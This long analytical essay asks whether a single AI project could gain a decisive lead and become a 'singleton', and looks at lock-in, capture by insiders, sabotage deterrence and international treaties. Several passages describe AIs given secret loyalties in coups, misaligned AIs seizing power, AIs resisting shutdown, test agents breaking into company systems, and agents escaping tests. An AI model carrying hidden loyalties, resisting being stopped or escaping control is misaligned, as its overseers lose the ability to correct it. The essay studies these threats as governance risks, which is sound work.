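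Several things could weaken the feedback as it gets going, including slow human review. Anthropic's engineers now produce code faster than people can review it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. If review takes a fifth of the working time and AI does everything else instantly, the whole job goes only five times faster.

Chips could be a tougher limit. Researchers test new algorithms by running experiments, which by one estimate took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. Even a thousand brilliant AI researchers would have to wait for results. This helps a well-funded rival, because the leader cannot get around a shared shortage through cleverness alone, but it hurts a rival that cannot afford as many chips.

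Burtsev adds that self-amplification can be temporary, since it ends once the easier improvements run out. Its speed is also limited by how long it takes to build the next system. If a new model takes six months to build, a company that spends more on research still has to wait six months to benefit from a better AI researcher, unless it also finds a way to shorten the cycle.

#### How large a jump could follow

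Forecasts of the jump vary widely. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden of the research group Forethought estimated how much better software would speed up progress if AI fully automated AI research. They put the chance of more than three years of progress in less than one year at about 60 per cent, and the chance of more than ten years' progress at about 20 per cent. These are judgements based on a model with very uncertain inputs.

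Even the smaller jump, three years of progress in one, would be very large. At the old speed of one doubling every four months, a rival would manage three doublings in that year while the leader managed nine. Two projects that started level would end the year a factor of 64 apart. But the rival would have to miss the acceleration for the whole year, and the leader's improvements would have to stay secret.

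Other forecasters expected much less. In August 2025, METR asked experts and experienced forecasters how likely it was that effective computing power, which counts both chips and better algorithms, would start growing three times as fast by 2029. Cunningham and colleagues report that the median expert gave this a 20 per cent chance and the median forecaster 8 per cent. METR's finding about Anthropic a year later suggests these forecasts may have been too low, although the two studies measured different things.

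### Turning a lead into power

The American nuclear monopoly lasted many times longer than recent leads in AI but did not produce a singleton, partly because the weapons took a long time to make. The United States had only nine bombs in 1946 and about fifty in 1948, while the Soviet Union had a very large army in Europe. The American government was also unwilling to start another world war to keep its monopoly.

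Theft helped end the American monopoly on nuclear weapons. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union details of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely followed that design. American intelligence had thought 1953 was more likely.

A company could lose a three-month lead in an afternoon if someone stole its AI model. AI would be easier to steal than the atomic bomb, because the Soviet Union needed years to produce plutonium even after it had the design, whereas someone who copies a model's weights can run it at once on ordinary AI chips. A thief with a tenth of the leader's chips could run only a tenth as many AI researchers and would probably fall behind again, but one with as many chips as the leader would also match its growth rate. Even a leading company's security may be poor, since OpenAI's own test agents broke into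 its internal systems.

A lead in AI could turn into power faster than a lead in bombs did, because a project with enough chips can make a million copies of a model without building a factory. Bostrom suggests that a leader could use its technology to stop others from catching up, especially in areas essential to its security.

A lead in one important skill might be enough to make an AI dominant. Zvi reports in *AI #197* that American security agencies recently issued a joint statement about advances in cryptography and computer security. Eight technology companies, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI, joined the government in calling for a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers. Zvi did not yet know what prompted the warnings. But if a project could secretly read its rivals' encrypted messages, seven weeks might be long enough to do them serious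 damage, even if its AI was only slightly better at everything else.

Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, AI progress is more likely to accelerate in narrow skills than in broad ones. AI may improve fastest where it can check its own answers, as in software and mathematics, and more slowly at messier work. A company with such an AI might be able to break into almost any computer but still be unable to run a port or win over a foreign government. The company would be dangerous, but much less able to govern than a singleton would need to be.

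Rivals could also slow the leader down instead of catching up. A cyberattack that shut the leader's main data centre for three months would erase a three-month lead, though sabotage between countries could lead to war. Local opposition could slow the leader even if rivals do nothing. Cunningham and colleagues note that it helped to stop at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. A company's own government could also take over a project that seemed about to dominate the world.

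### What would change the odds

One company's AI seems unlikely to become dominant at present. Rivals reach each new level within months, several of them use AI to speed up their own research, and a better model alone isn't enough to turn a lead into control. This favours Hanson's view that the gains will spread. However, the evidence on speed now supports Yudkowsky more than it did, and if feedback rose from 9 to 15 per cent a point, past leads would be a poor guide to future ones.

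A single winner would be more likely if one company led for a year and its lead grew with each model. The same would be true if a company stopped selling its best AI and used it only for research, because it would keep its methods from competitors and begin to resemble UberTool. Outsiders might not notice such a lead, so the access that METR had at Anthropic would be valuable at other companies too. Crossing the 15 per cent threshold well before the rest, or learning to protect its weights while its rivals could not, would also make one company more likely to win.

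It would be most reassuring if the lead kept changing hands after AI had taken over most AI research, because that would mean leaks and parallel discoveries were still happening despite the change that Yudkowsky expected to end them. A single winner would also become less likely if rivals kept reproducing new methods within weeks, or if each additional point on the index took more research effort than the last. Open-weight models, now about four months behind, would limit a leader further if they got closer.

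The singleton hypothesis could be true even if a sudden winner is very unlikely, because values could slowly converge or independent powers could agree to create a common authority.

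## Why a singleton could be dangerous even if meant well

Even if one project got far enough ahead to build a singleton, and its members sincerely wanted to help everyone, the result could be a disaster. The singleton might contain a mistake that nobody outside could correct, a few insiders might take control of it, or the attempt to build it might start a war.

### Mistakes that no one outside could correct

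According to Bostrom, a major risk of creating a singleton is that it turns out bad. A state that goes bad ruins mainly itself, but a singleton that goes bad takes the whole civilisation with it, because "all the eggs are in one basket".

A singleton can make a disaster for all of humanity more likely even if it doesn't increase the average number of people harmed. Suppose humanity is divided into ten equally large states, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of ending up with a disastrous government. On average, a tenth of humanity lives under such a government, the same as with a singleton that has a 10 per cent chance of being disastrous. But the chance that all ten states fail together is one in ten billion, compared with one in ten for the singleton. Anyone who thinks that losing all of humanity is much more than ten times as bad as losing a tenth of it should prefer the ten states.

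Bostrom's other point seems more important. A bad singleton would face none of the outside pressures that can help a state recover from a ruinous economic system. Such a state may fall behind its competitors, and other states may invade or intervene. Some of its people may emigrate, foreign technology may spread into it, and more successful societies may inspire reform or revolution. East Germany lost roughly three million people to the West before it built the Berlin Wall in 1961, and many of those who stayed could compare their lives with what they saw on West German television.

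Suppose a state has a 1 per cent chance of going bad in any year, and outside pressure gives a bad state a 5 per cent chance of recovering each year. In the long run, about a sixth of states are bad at any one time. A singleton that has the same 1 per cent chance of going bad, but can't recover, has a 63 per cent chance of being bad after one century and a 99 per cent chance after five. To keep that chance down to a sixth after five centuries, its yearly chance of going bad would have to be less than about 0.04 per cent.

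Bostrom replies that a good singleton might deliberately maintain a variety of societies and regions. This would catch many ordinary mistakes. If one region ran its schools badly, parents could see better schools in the next region and move. But it wouldn't reveal a mistake in a rule that applied to every region, because nobody could see what life was like without that rule. The variety would also give people little protection from a singleton that had gone bad, because the singleton could abolish it.

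### Lock-in

Mistakes in a singleton's values would do more harm if those values never changed. According to the forum post *What is lock-in?*, the physicist Jess Riedel uses Bostrom's concept of a singleton to define lock-in as an AGI singleton having values that don't change over time. On this definition, even a singleton that stayed friendly forever would be a case of lock-in. Keeping values fixed would preserve mistaken ones as well as good ones. If a singleton had formed in 1800 with the values of governments at the time, it might still be enforcing slavery.

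No human institution has been that stable, partly because people die, misread their instructions and disobey. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that AGI could remove most of these causes of change. An institution could store its goals in exact detail, along with copies of AIs that understood them, and restart those copies whenever a new question came up. The original AIs could also check whether later ones had drifted from those goals. AI workers and police that shared the institution's goals would have no reason to rebel.

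Preserving the information is the easy part. Suppose an institution keeps three copies of a yes-or-no rule, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of flipping in any year, and once a year resets all three to match the majority. The chance that the majority is wrong at any given reset is about 3 in 10,000. With five copies, it falls to about 1 in 100,000, and each further pair of copies makes it roughly thirty times smaller.

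Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that an AGI-based institution could pursue its goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions, if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and let it defend itself. Such an institution would need AIs that reliably pursue the goals people give them, so progress in alignment would make it easier to lock in goals, whether good or bad.

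Predictions on this scale are hard to test. Holden Karnofsky earlier suggested that advanced AI could lead to societies that are stable for billions of years, but in *Weak point in “most important century”*, on his blog Cold Takes, he listed this among the weakest points of his argument and called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-In* is more thorough, but no one has observed an institution run by AGIs for even a year. The danger doesn't depend on such long timescales, though, since even a few centuries under a bad singleton would be terrible.

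The economist Bryan Caplan raised a similar worry in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He argued that totalitarian regimes have two main weaknesses. One is succession, because a dictator eventually dies and the next leader may be less committed, as happened after Stalin and Mao. The other is the outside world, which can defeat the regime in war or show its people that life is better elsewhere. A world government would have no outside world, and new technology might solve the succession problem.

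Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and then last for at least another thousand. He lowered this to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and raised it to 25 per cent if only one remains. These are guesses, and he was thinking of human rulers. A truly Friendly AI might be the best protection against totalitarianism. But by Caplan's reasoning, people would depend heavily on its friendliness because they would have nowhere left to flee.

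#### Keeping a singleton correctable

An obvious remedy, building a singleton that people can still correct, creates another danger because whoever has the power to redirect a dominant AI can also misuse it.

Suppose that nine people hold this power. Each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wanting to misuse it, and an independent 10 per cent chance of failing to recognise a real mistake. The results depend on how many of them must agree:

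| Who must agree | Chance that enough of them want to misuse the power | Chance that they correct a real mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 61% | Almost 100% |
| Any five | 0.09% | 99.9% |
| All nine | One in a billion | 39% |

Requiring five looks ideal only because the nine people in the example decide independently. If one government appoints all of them, they may act almost like a single person, and the chance of misuse rises back towards 10 per cent. A superintelligence with bad goals might also persuade or deceive all nine at once. Neyman's proposal, in which the major powers could change or retire a night-watchman AI by consensus, is close to the last row. Requiring consensus makes misuse very hard, but a single government that benefits from a mistake could block its correction.

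It would be safer if these people could stop the AI but not give it new goals, a limit similar to the one on Yudkowsky's Last Judge. A corrupt majority could then end the AI's protection but couldn't use the AI to rule the world. The AI would have to be unable to resist being stopped, or nobody could correct it. But the people with the power to stop it would then be part of the agency at the top, and their own institutions would have to stay trustworthy for as long as the singleton lasted.

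### Capture by a few people

Seizing a country has usually required many people's cooperation. Soldiers have to follow the plotters' orders, officials have to keep working, and most people who know of the plot have to keep quiet. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could replace many of these people, letting a small group seize power without them. The group might use AI workers openly loyal to an organisation's leaders, or AIs with secret loyalties. It might also have exclusive access to abilities useful in a coup, such as planning, hacking and weapons design.

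Replacing people with AIs makes a plot easier to keep secret. If a plot needs 500 people and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of exposing it, the chance that it stays secret is 0.99^500, or less than 1 per cent. If AIs do most of the work and only ten people need to know, the chance is about 90 per cent.

A project that promises to benefit everyone could be especially vulnerable to such a plot. A laboratory's charter might say that its AI will serve all humanity. But as its AIs took over the research, the director would need fewer engineers who might object to a change of plan. A few people who controlled training could give the AI a secret loyalty, which it could pass on to its successors if it helped train them. The laboratory might keep its best model private for good safety reasons, but this would also give insiders abilities that no one else had. The public might keep trusting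 the charter until the takeover was complete.

The plotters need not have planned this from the start. A director who sincerely believes in the charter might conclude during a crisis that the board is too slow and that humanity would be safer if he took charge for a while.

Better alignment doesn't solve this problem by itself, because an AI that obeys its controllers perfectly would also obey them during a coup. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend rules against AIs assisting with coups, audits that look for secret loyalties, and wider sharing of access and information. These measures seem sensible, and several independent auditors would be much harder to corrupt than one. But they all require outsiders to see much of the project's work, which is difficult if the project keeps its methods secret to stay ahead.

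Human plotters might not keep the power they seized. A commenter on the post about *AI-enabled coups* argued that anyone who attempted one would make it very easy for misaligned AIs to take power, because the plotters would have to trust the AIs to carry out the takeover and couldn't easily use other people to control them. The commenter added that if the AIs did hand power to the plotters, this would be some evidence that alignment was working.

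### The attempt itself

In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, competition to be first can reduce safety. A well-meaning project that joins such a race adds another competitor. Suppose four projects are equally likely to win, and each has a 10 per cent chance of building a good singleton if it wins. If a fifth, more careful project with a 30 per cent chance joins, and all five are equally likely to win, the overall chance of a good result rises from 10 to 14 per cent. But if the extra competition makes the other four hurry, and their chances fall to 5 per cent each, the overall chance returns to 10 per cent.

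The newcomer's benefit is easier to lose when there are already many projects. With nine existing projects, the newcomer raises the overall chance only to 12 per cent, and the gain disappears if the others' chances fall from 10 to about 8 per cent.

#### Sabotage by rivals

A government that expects a rival to dominate it forever may decide to strike first. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases a theory of deterrence on this, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. If a state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. They might start covertly, move on to open cyberattacks and finally bomb data centres. A state that expects this should decide not to make the bid.

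Good intentions wouldn't remove rivals' motive for sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that Russia would not be reassured by an American promise to use a superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. Such a promise is hard to enforce because the usual forms of international pressure would no longer work on a country that dominated all the others.

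Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, divides the prediction into three claims, using the United States as the leader in AI and China as its rival:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70 per cent likely).
2. If so, China attacks American AI projects and delays them by at least six months (60 per cent).
3. If so, the United States backs down to avoid a world war (60 per cent).

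Multiplying these gives about 25 per cent for the whole prediction. The same figures imply a 17 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States does not back down. This is the most frightening outcome, and a project meant to protect humanity could cause it without ever building a singleton.

Critics doubt that states would know when to attack. Hendrycks suggests a red line when thousands of AIs are doing AI research with no human involvement. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this is about the last point at which anyone could react, and that a state could approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that rivals would also have trouble seeing what was going on. States could demand inspections under threat of sabotage, but MIRI calls this circular, because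 they would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

Sabotage may also only delay a project, since developers can go back to a saved version of a damaged model. The Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached, according to MIRI. If delay isn't enough to deter a state that hopes to rule the world, its rivals would have to threaten broader punishment, which would increase the risk of war.

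A related objection, from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, is that a state which gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. It might therefore decide that it has little to lose by trying. Suppose that success is worth G, sabotage works with probability s, and a state whose project is sabotaged suffers an extra loss L compared with a state that gave up. Trying pays unless

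sL > (1 − s)G.

If success is worth ten times the extra loss, sabotage must work more than 91 per cent of the time to deter the attempt. If there is no extra loss, it must work every time.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can help without stopping every attempt. A state that hardens its project against attack must divert resources to do so, which slows the project, and other states can treat its refusal to negotiate as a warning. They also deny that deterrence requires precise red lines. American generals have suggested they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and rivals seem reluctant to test that threat even though the generals haven't said exactly how destructive the attack would have to be.

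In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford argues that MAIM lacks the features that made nuclear deterrence effective, including clear red lines and a reliable way to identify and punish an attacker. Hendrycks and Khoja think this is the wrong standard, because sabotage is meant to stop a project before it succeeds, not to punish anyone afterwards. That is a fair answer about attribution, since sabotage can stop a project even if the attacker is never identified. It is less reassuring about escalation, because a country that can't tell who attacked it might retaliate against the wrong rival.

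Hendrycks and Khoja defend MAIM more broadly by arguing that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence, and that deterrence would at least make the race more orderly. This may be right, but their argument makes a unilateral attempt to build a singleton look worse. Even if MAIM would keep the peace poorly, an attempt to dominate the world still gives rivals a reason to strike.

A project needs strong security to stop thieves from copying its AI, but a rival may see that security as preparation for a bid for dominance that no one can stop. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and sabotage, deterrence would depend solely on the threat of missile attacks, which would be dangerously unstable.

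#### Critch's objection to pivotal acts

A project can also do harm just by planning to stop its rivals by force, as the AI researcher Andrew Critch argues in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022). He examines an argument he says he has heard from dozens of people, that the first group to build a safe AGI should use it to destroy other projects' hardware. Otherwise, the argument goes, one of those projects will probably build an unsafe AGI, which could cause human extinction.

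Critch accepts the two premises, except that he thinks the world, not just the first group, would be letting the other projects continue. He rejects the conclusion because the group doesn't have to shut down the others itself. Long before it has an AGI, it will probably have other surprising systems that it can show to influential outsiders, who may then help to regulate AI.

He also expects the plan to damage the group from within. The group would have to hire people willing to attack other companies, or at least to tolerate such attacks. Other institutions would stop cooperating with it, and new employees with different opinions would come under suspicion. As staff moved between companies, rivals would learn of the plan, fear for their own safety and take more risks to finish first. Once the group had a powerful AI, it would feel pressure to use the AI before anyone could intervene.

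In a second post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch adds that the head of such a company should be nervous too, because employees who are willing to violate other people's boundaries for the greater good might leave with a copy of the AI and use it against their employer. The plan would therefore make capture more likely.

Several commenters on the first post agreed that unilateral plans have bad effects but thought Critch had missed why anyone considers them. Supporters of pivotal acts mostly expect that governments won't listen. One commenter wrote that "humanity should do X" is not a plan. Another questioned a premise Critch had accepted, arguing that a safe AGI might protect people by producing vaccines, deterring attacks and helping others cooperate while other projects carried on.

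Critch wants humanity to be able to shut down runaway AIs in an emergency, but he doesn't want AI companies to plan or build that ability. In his second post, he imagines many states and companies each contributing part of a worldwide defence, including devices that disable computers running rogue AIs. In the comments, Yudkowsky asked who would monitor every computer and what would happen to countries that refused. He argued that such a plan sounds less frightening than burning all GPUs mainly because it is vague.

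Yudkowsky is right that spreading the work among many institutions doesn't remove the coercion, but it does change how rivals are likely to react. A government that helps to design a system has less reason to bomb it than one that finds out about it from its spies. Critch's objection is therefore strong against a secret plan by one company, but weaker against a defence that many governments have openly agreed to build.

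### How good the odds would have to be

Creating a singleton is better than leaving power divided only if the singleton is likely enough to turn out good. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a good singleton is worth 100, a bad one is worth 0, and no one can undo either outcome. If the chance that the singleton is good is p, creating it has an expected value of 100p.

In the multipolar world, the chance of a grave error is 4 per cent each year, but people correct three-quarters of these errors before the damage becomes permanent, so the yearly hazard h is 1 per cent. The yearly chance r that the world reaches lasting safety in some other way, such as better methods or a treaty, is 2 per cent. That outcome is worth 90, slightly less than a good singleton, because the separate powers would still waste something on rivalry.

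Lasting safety comes before catastrophe with probability r / (r + h), or two-thirds. The two choices are equal when

100p = 90 × r / (r + h) = 60.

The singleton is the better choice only if p is above 60 per cent. Changing one assumption at a time moves this figure a long way:

| Change | Break-even value of p |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| People correct 95% of grave errors | 82% |
| People correct none of them | 30% |
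| The yearly chance of reaching lasting safety falls to 0.5% | 30% |
| A bad singleton is worth −100, because it causes suffering worse than extinction | 80% |
| The attempt has a 20% chance of starting a war that destroys everything | 75% |
| People can return a quarter of bad singletons to the original multipolar world | 53% |

Someone who thinks independent powers almost never correct their mistakes should therefore accept a singleton at much worse odds than someone who trusts those powers more. Views about the worst case also matter, because the break-even chance rises to about 96 per cent if a bad singleton is worth −1,000 instead of −100.

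A project can easily overestimate p. Suppose it has a 90 per cent chance of making its AI Friendly and, if it does, a 90 per cent chance of keeping it that way. Then p is 81 per cent, well above 60 per cent. But if there is also a 30 per cent chance that a few insiders capture the AI and use it badly, p falls to about 57 per cent. A project that considers only alignment could therefore make the wrong choice even if its alignment estimates are correct.

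A project could also wait. Suppose that p is 50 per cent now and ten years of research would raise it to 70. At a yearly hazard of 1 per cent, the world has about a 90 per cent chance of getting through those ten years. Ignoring other routes to safety, waiting is then worth about 63 (90 per cent of 70), compared with 50 for acting now. If people corrected none of their errors and the yearly hazard was 4 per cent, waiting would be worth only about 47.

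As a rough rule, waiting another year is worthwhile if it raises p by a larger percentage than the yearly hazard. Raising p from 50 to 51 per cent is a 2 per cent increase, so it justifies the wait if the hazard is 1 per cent but not if it is 4 per cent. The hazard has to include the chance that a more careless project builds a bad singleton in the meantime. A group in a close race will fear this most and may easily exaggerate it.

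## Whether several powers could do it by agreement

Gambling on a singleton makes less sense if independent powers can agree on limits to dangerous AI and enforce them together. Such an agreement would solve global coordination problems, which is the main reason people want a singleton, without any AI having to dominate the world. But no one can force a country to sign a treaty, and some countries will refuse.

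### Treaties that some countries don't join

The economist Scott Barrett studied this problem in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), looking for treaties that countries would join and keep purely out of self-interest. He found that such a treaty tends to attract many members only when they would gain little from cooperating.

An example with ten equal countries shows why. A country that holds back from some harmful activity loses 3.5 but gives every country, itself included, a benefit of 1. If all ten hold back, each gains 6.5. But a country that leaves the treaty avoids the loss of 3.5 and forgoes a benefit of only 1, as long as the others keep holding back. Members therefore leave until four remain, who gain just 0.5 each. None of these four leaves, because the other three would then stop holding back too. The six outsiders gain 4 each without holding back. If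 a country loses 8.5 by holding back instead, nine countries stay in the treaty, but even full cooperation would gain each country only 1.5.

Many treaties have a minimum-participation clause, so they take effect only after a certain number of countries have joined. If the clause in the first example requires all ten, a single refusal leaves everyone with nothing, so each country should sign. But the threat to abandon the treaty may be empty. Once nine countries have signed, they could gain 5.5 each by going ahead without the tenth, which would gain 9 by staying out.

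Penalties for outsiders can solve this. Suppose members restrict trade with outsiders, which lowers an outsider's payoff by 0.5 for each member. Joining lowers a country's payoff by a net 2.5, so a country prefers to join once more than five others are in. With fewer members, the treaty collapses, and with more, everyone else wants to join. A clause that starts the treaty at seven members then makes it safe to sign early, because no country gives anything up until there are enough members to attract the rest. Benefits that only members receive, such as shared technology, work the same way.

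In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), Barrett explains the success of the Montreal Protocol partly by this combination. The protocol is a 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It could take effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals, had joined. It banned trade in the chemicals with non-members, and its members later set up a fund to help poorer countries pay for compliance. Every country in the United Nations has now joined.

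Outsiders would be more dangerous to an AI treaty than they were to the ozone treaty. A country that kept making the banned chemicals did limited damage to the ozone layer, but one outsider that built a hostile superintelligence could make everyone else's restraint worthless. The members of an AI treaty must therefore be able both to attract outsiders and, until they join, to stop them from building the most dangerous systems.

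### Small groups, low costs and fear of failure

Voluntary agreements can also work among people who share a norm. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2020) models AI researchers who can either follow a safety norm or ignore it. A researcher who follows it gives up a fraction c of what they have. If too few people in the group follow it, then with probability r everyone in the group loses a fraction m of what they have.

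A researcher who cares only about their own payoff should follow the norm when

c < rm × P,

where P is the chance that their choice decides whether the group reaches its threshold. Take a group of five that needs three people to cooperate, and say the other four are each as likely as not to do so. P is then 37.5 per cent. If failure carries an 80 per cent chance of losing everything, it is worth paying up to 30 per cent of what one has to cooperate. In a group of 20 that needs 12, P is about 14 per cent and cooperation is worth only about 12 per cent.

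This fits the main result of LaCroix and Mohseni's simulations, in which cooperation does best in small groups where it requires little sacrifice and people think failure is likely to hurt them. Cooperation depends on the risk people perceive, so if researchers in the group of five put the chance of disaster at 10 per cent instead of 80, they should refuse to give up more than about 4 per cent.

The result supports starting an AI agreement with a few powers instead of asking 190 governments to sign at once. But the model covers only what happens inside the group, and a successful group of five would still be exposed to everyone outside it. The model also assumes that people who say they will cooperate do so, and governments negotiating about superintelligence will not assume that about each other.

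### Counting chips

The most detailed treaty proposal comes from MIRI's Technical Governance Team. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop AI from becoming much more capable until it is safe to continue. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

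Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. The coalition they propose would therefore offer other countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and block sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out. If a country tried to build a superintelligence anyway, the coalition could impose sanctions and, if these failed, disrupt the project by other means.

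Training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations would be illegal. Those between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The upper limit is strict, since Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5 took about 66 times as many operations. People could keep using existing models.

The coalition could check compliance because training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and few companies can make them. Its members would look for existing chips using sales records, electricity consumption, whistleblowers and inspections, and would track new ones from the factory. The agreement would bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about 500,000 dollars in 2025, outside a monitored site. If each chip does 10^15 useful operations a second, 16 of them could finish a training run of 10^22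 operations in about a week, but a run of 10^24 would take two years.

Counting chips would not be enough for long, because the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a run of 10^22 operations, which needs no approval, would produce a model as capable as one that takes 10^24 today. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to ban research that makes general AI more capable. The research ban is probably the hardest part to enforce, because an algorithm can fit on a memory stick. They point out that perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers.

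A country might also break the treaty openly, using chips it already has. If inspectors have a 10 per cent chance of discovering a secret project in any month, they will catch 92 per cent of two-year projects but only 47 per cent of six-month ones. Destroying the chips and the factories would give the coalition much more time to react, perhaps a decade, but people would lose the AI services they already use. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips, and they admit this may not be the best trade-off.

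They also admit that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers. They answer that without a treaty, between one and ten people could end up controlling an aligned superintelligence. That is a good reason to accept some surveillance, but it doesn't show that governments would give up the surveillance afterwards.

The halt could last decades. If the agreement has a 2 per cent chance of collapsing in any year, it has a 67 per cent chance of lasting 20 years and a 36 per cent chance of lasting 50. To be useful, a treaty has to last until the alignment problem is solved.

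### Yudkowsky's change of strategy

In 2008, Yudkowsky thought local strategies were the most plausible, and wrote that halting a technology completely tends to require unanimity. He now wants an international halt. In his 2023 *Time* essay, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, he called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. He wanted governments to track every AI chip sold and to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

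His main reason is that he no longer expects anyone to build a Friendly AI in time. Engineers make a modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers until it behaves well in training. They don't write its goals, and nobody can read its goals from the numbers. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, no matter who built it, and that people would have no chance to learn from the mistake.

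The earlier card example shows how this changes his strategy. In that example, the Friendly superintelligence came first 20 per cent of the time. If each new AI's chance of being Friendly falls from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent, it comes first only about once in 400 tries. A careful project then gains almost nothing by entering the race, and the only good move is to stop building new AIs until someone knows how to make them more likely to be Friendly.

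Yudkowsky still doesn't think world politics is easy. But although every country would have to comply with a halt, not all of them would have to consent, because a coalition that controls the supply of chips could impose it on a few that refuse. Leaders would also have a selfish reason to agree if they believed that winning the race would kill them too.

Someone who thinks alignment is much more likely to succeed may reasonably prefer a shorter pause, since a halt of several decades would also delay new medicines and other benefits. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is too high, because governments impose strict rules on nuclear power and other industries to guard against far smaller risks. This is a convincing argument for drastic action, but whether it justifies stopping for decades depends on how much of the risk the extra years would remove.

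### What companies and governments have agreed

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, made a less drastic proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on how fast to advance, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for its competitors, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

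Evaluators burden a company much less than slowing down does. If American companies halved their pace while Chinese companies, now about seven months behind, kept theirs, the Chinese companies would catch up in 14 months. Slower progress in the United States might also slow companies that copy its methods, but an agreement among American companies would eventually need to include China.

In September 2026, the US and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The two governments have also agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents (The Straits Times, 2026,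 *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* in The Straits Times. In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), the Chinese state media outlet Global Times quoted Xi as wanting the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control.

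After the talks, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that the understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

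A warning channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, for instance if one country's AI agents escaped from a test and attacked the other's computers. But so far the governments have announced no limits on training, no inspections and no penalties. Three days before the summit, the United States introduced rules restricting remote access to advanced chips. The draft treaty would use similar controls against outsiders, but these rules target the country the United States would most need as a partner.

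Low perceived risk may be the largest obstacle to an agreement. VOA reported that Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence and called the technology "almost completely good", though he added that it needs careful oversight. In LaCroix and Mohseni's terms, he seems to put rm much lower than Yudkowsky does, so he would accept only an agreement that required few sacrifices. A frightening incident could quickly change his view.

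### When the AIs are aligned but the result is bad

Even a successful treaty might leave the world with many AIs serving different owners. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, describe three ways that groups of AIs can fail:

- Miscoordination: AIs with the same goal get in each other's way, as when two self-driving cars swerve in the same direction to avoid a crash.
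- Conflict: AIs with different goals fail to cooperate. For example, two armies' AIs might each obey their generals perfectly and start a war.
- Collusion: AIs cooperate when people want them to compete, as when two shops' pricing systems both keep prices high.

Very small differences in goals can cause a terrible result. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) gives an example in which two AIs each provide one part of a service and choose that part's quality, from 0 to 7. The service is only as good as its worse part, and people care only about the quality of the service. The AIs care about that too, but the one that chose the lower quality also gets a bonus of 4. If they choose the same quality, each gets a bonus of 2.

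| A's quality | B's quality | A's payoff | B's payoff | Quality of the service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| 6 | 7 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
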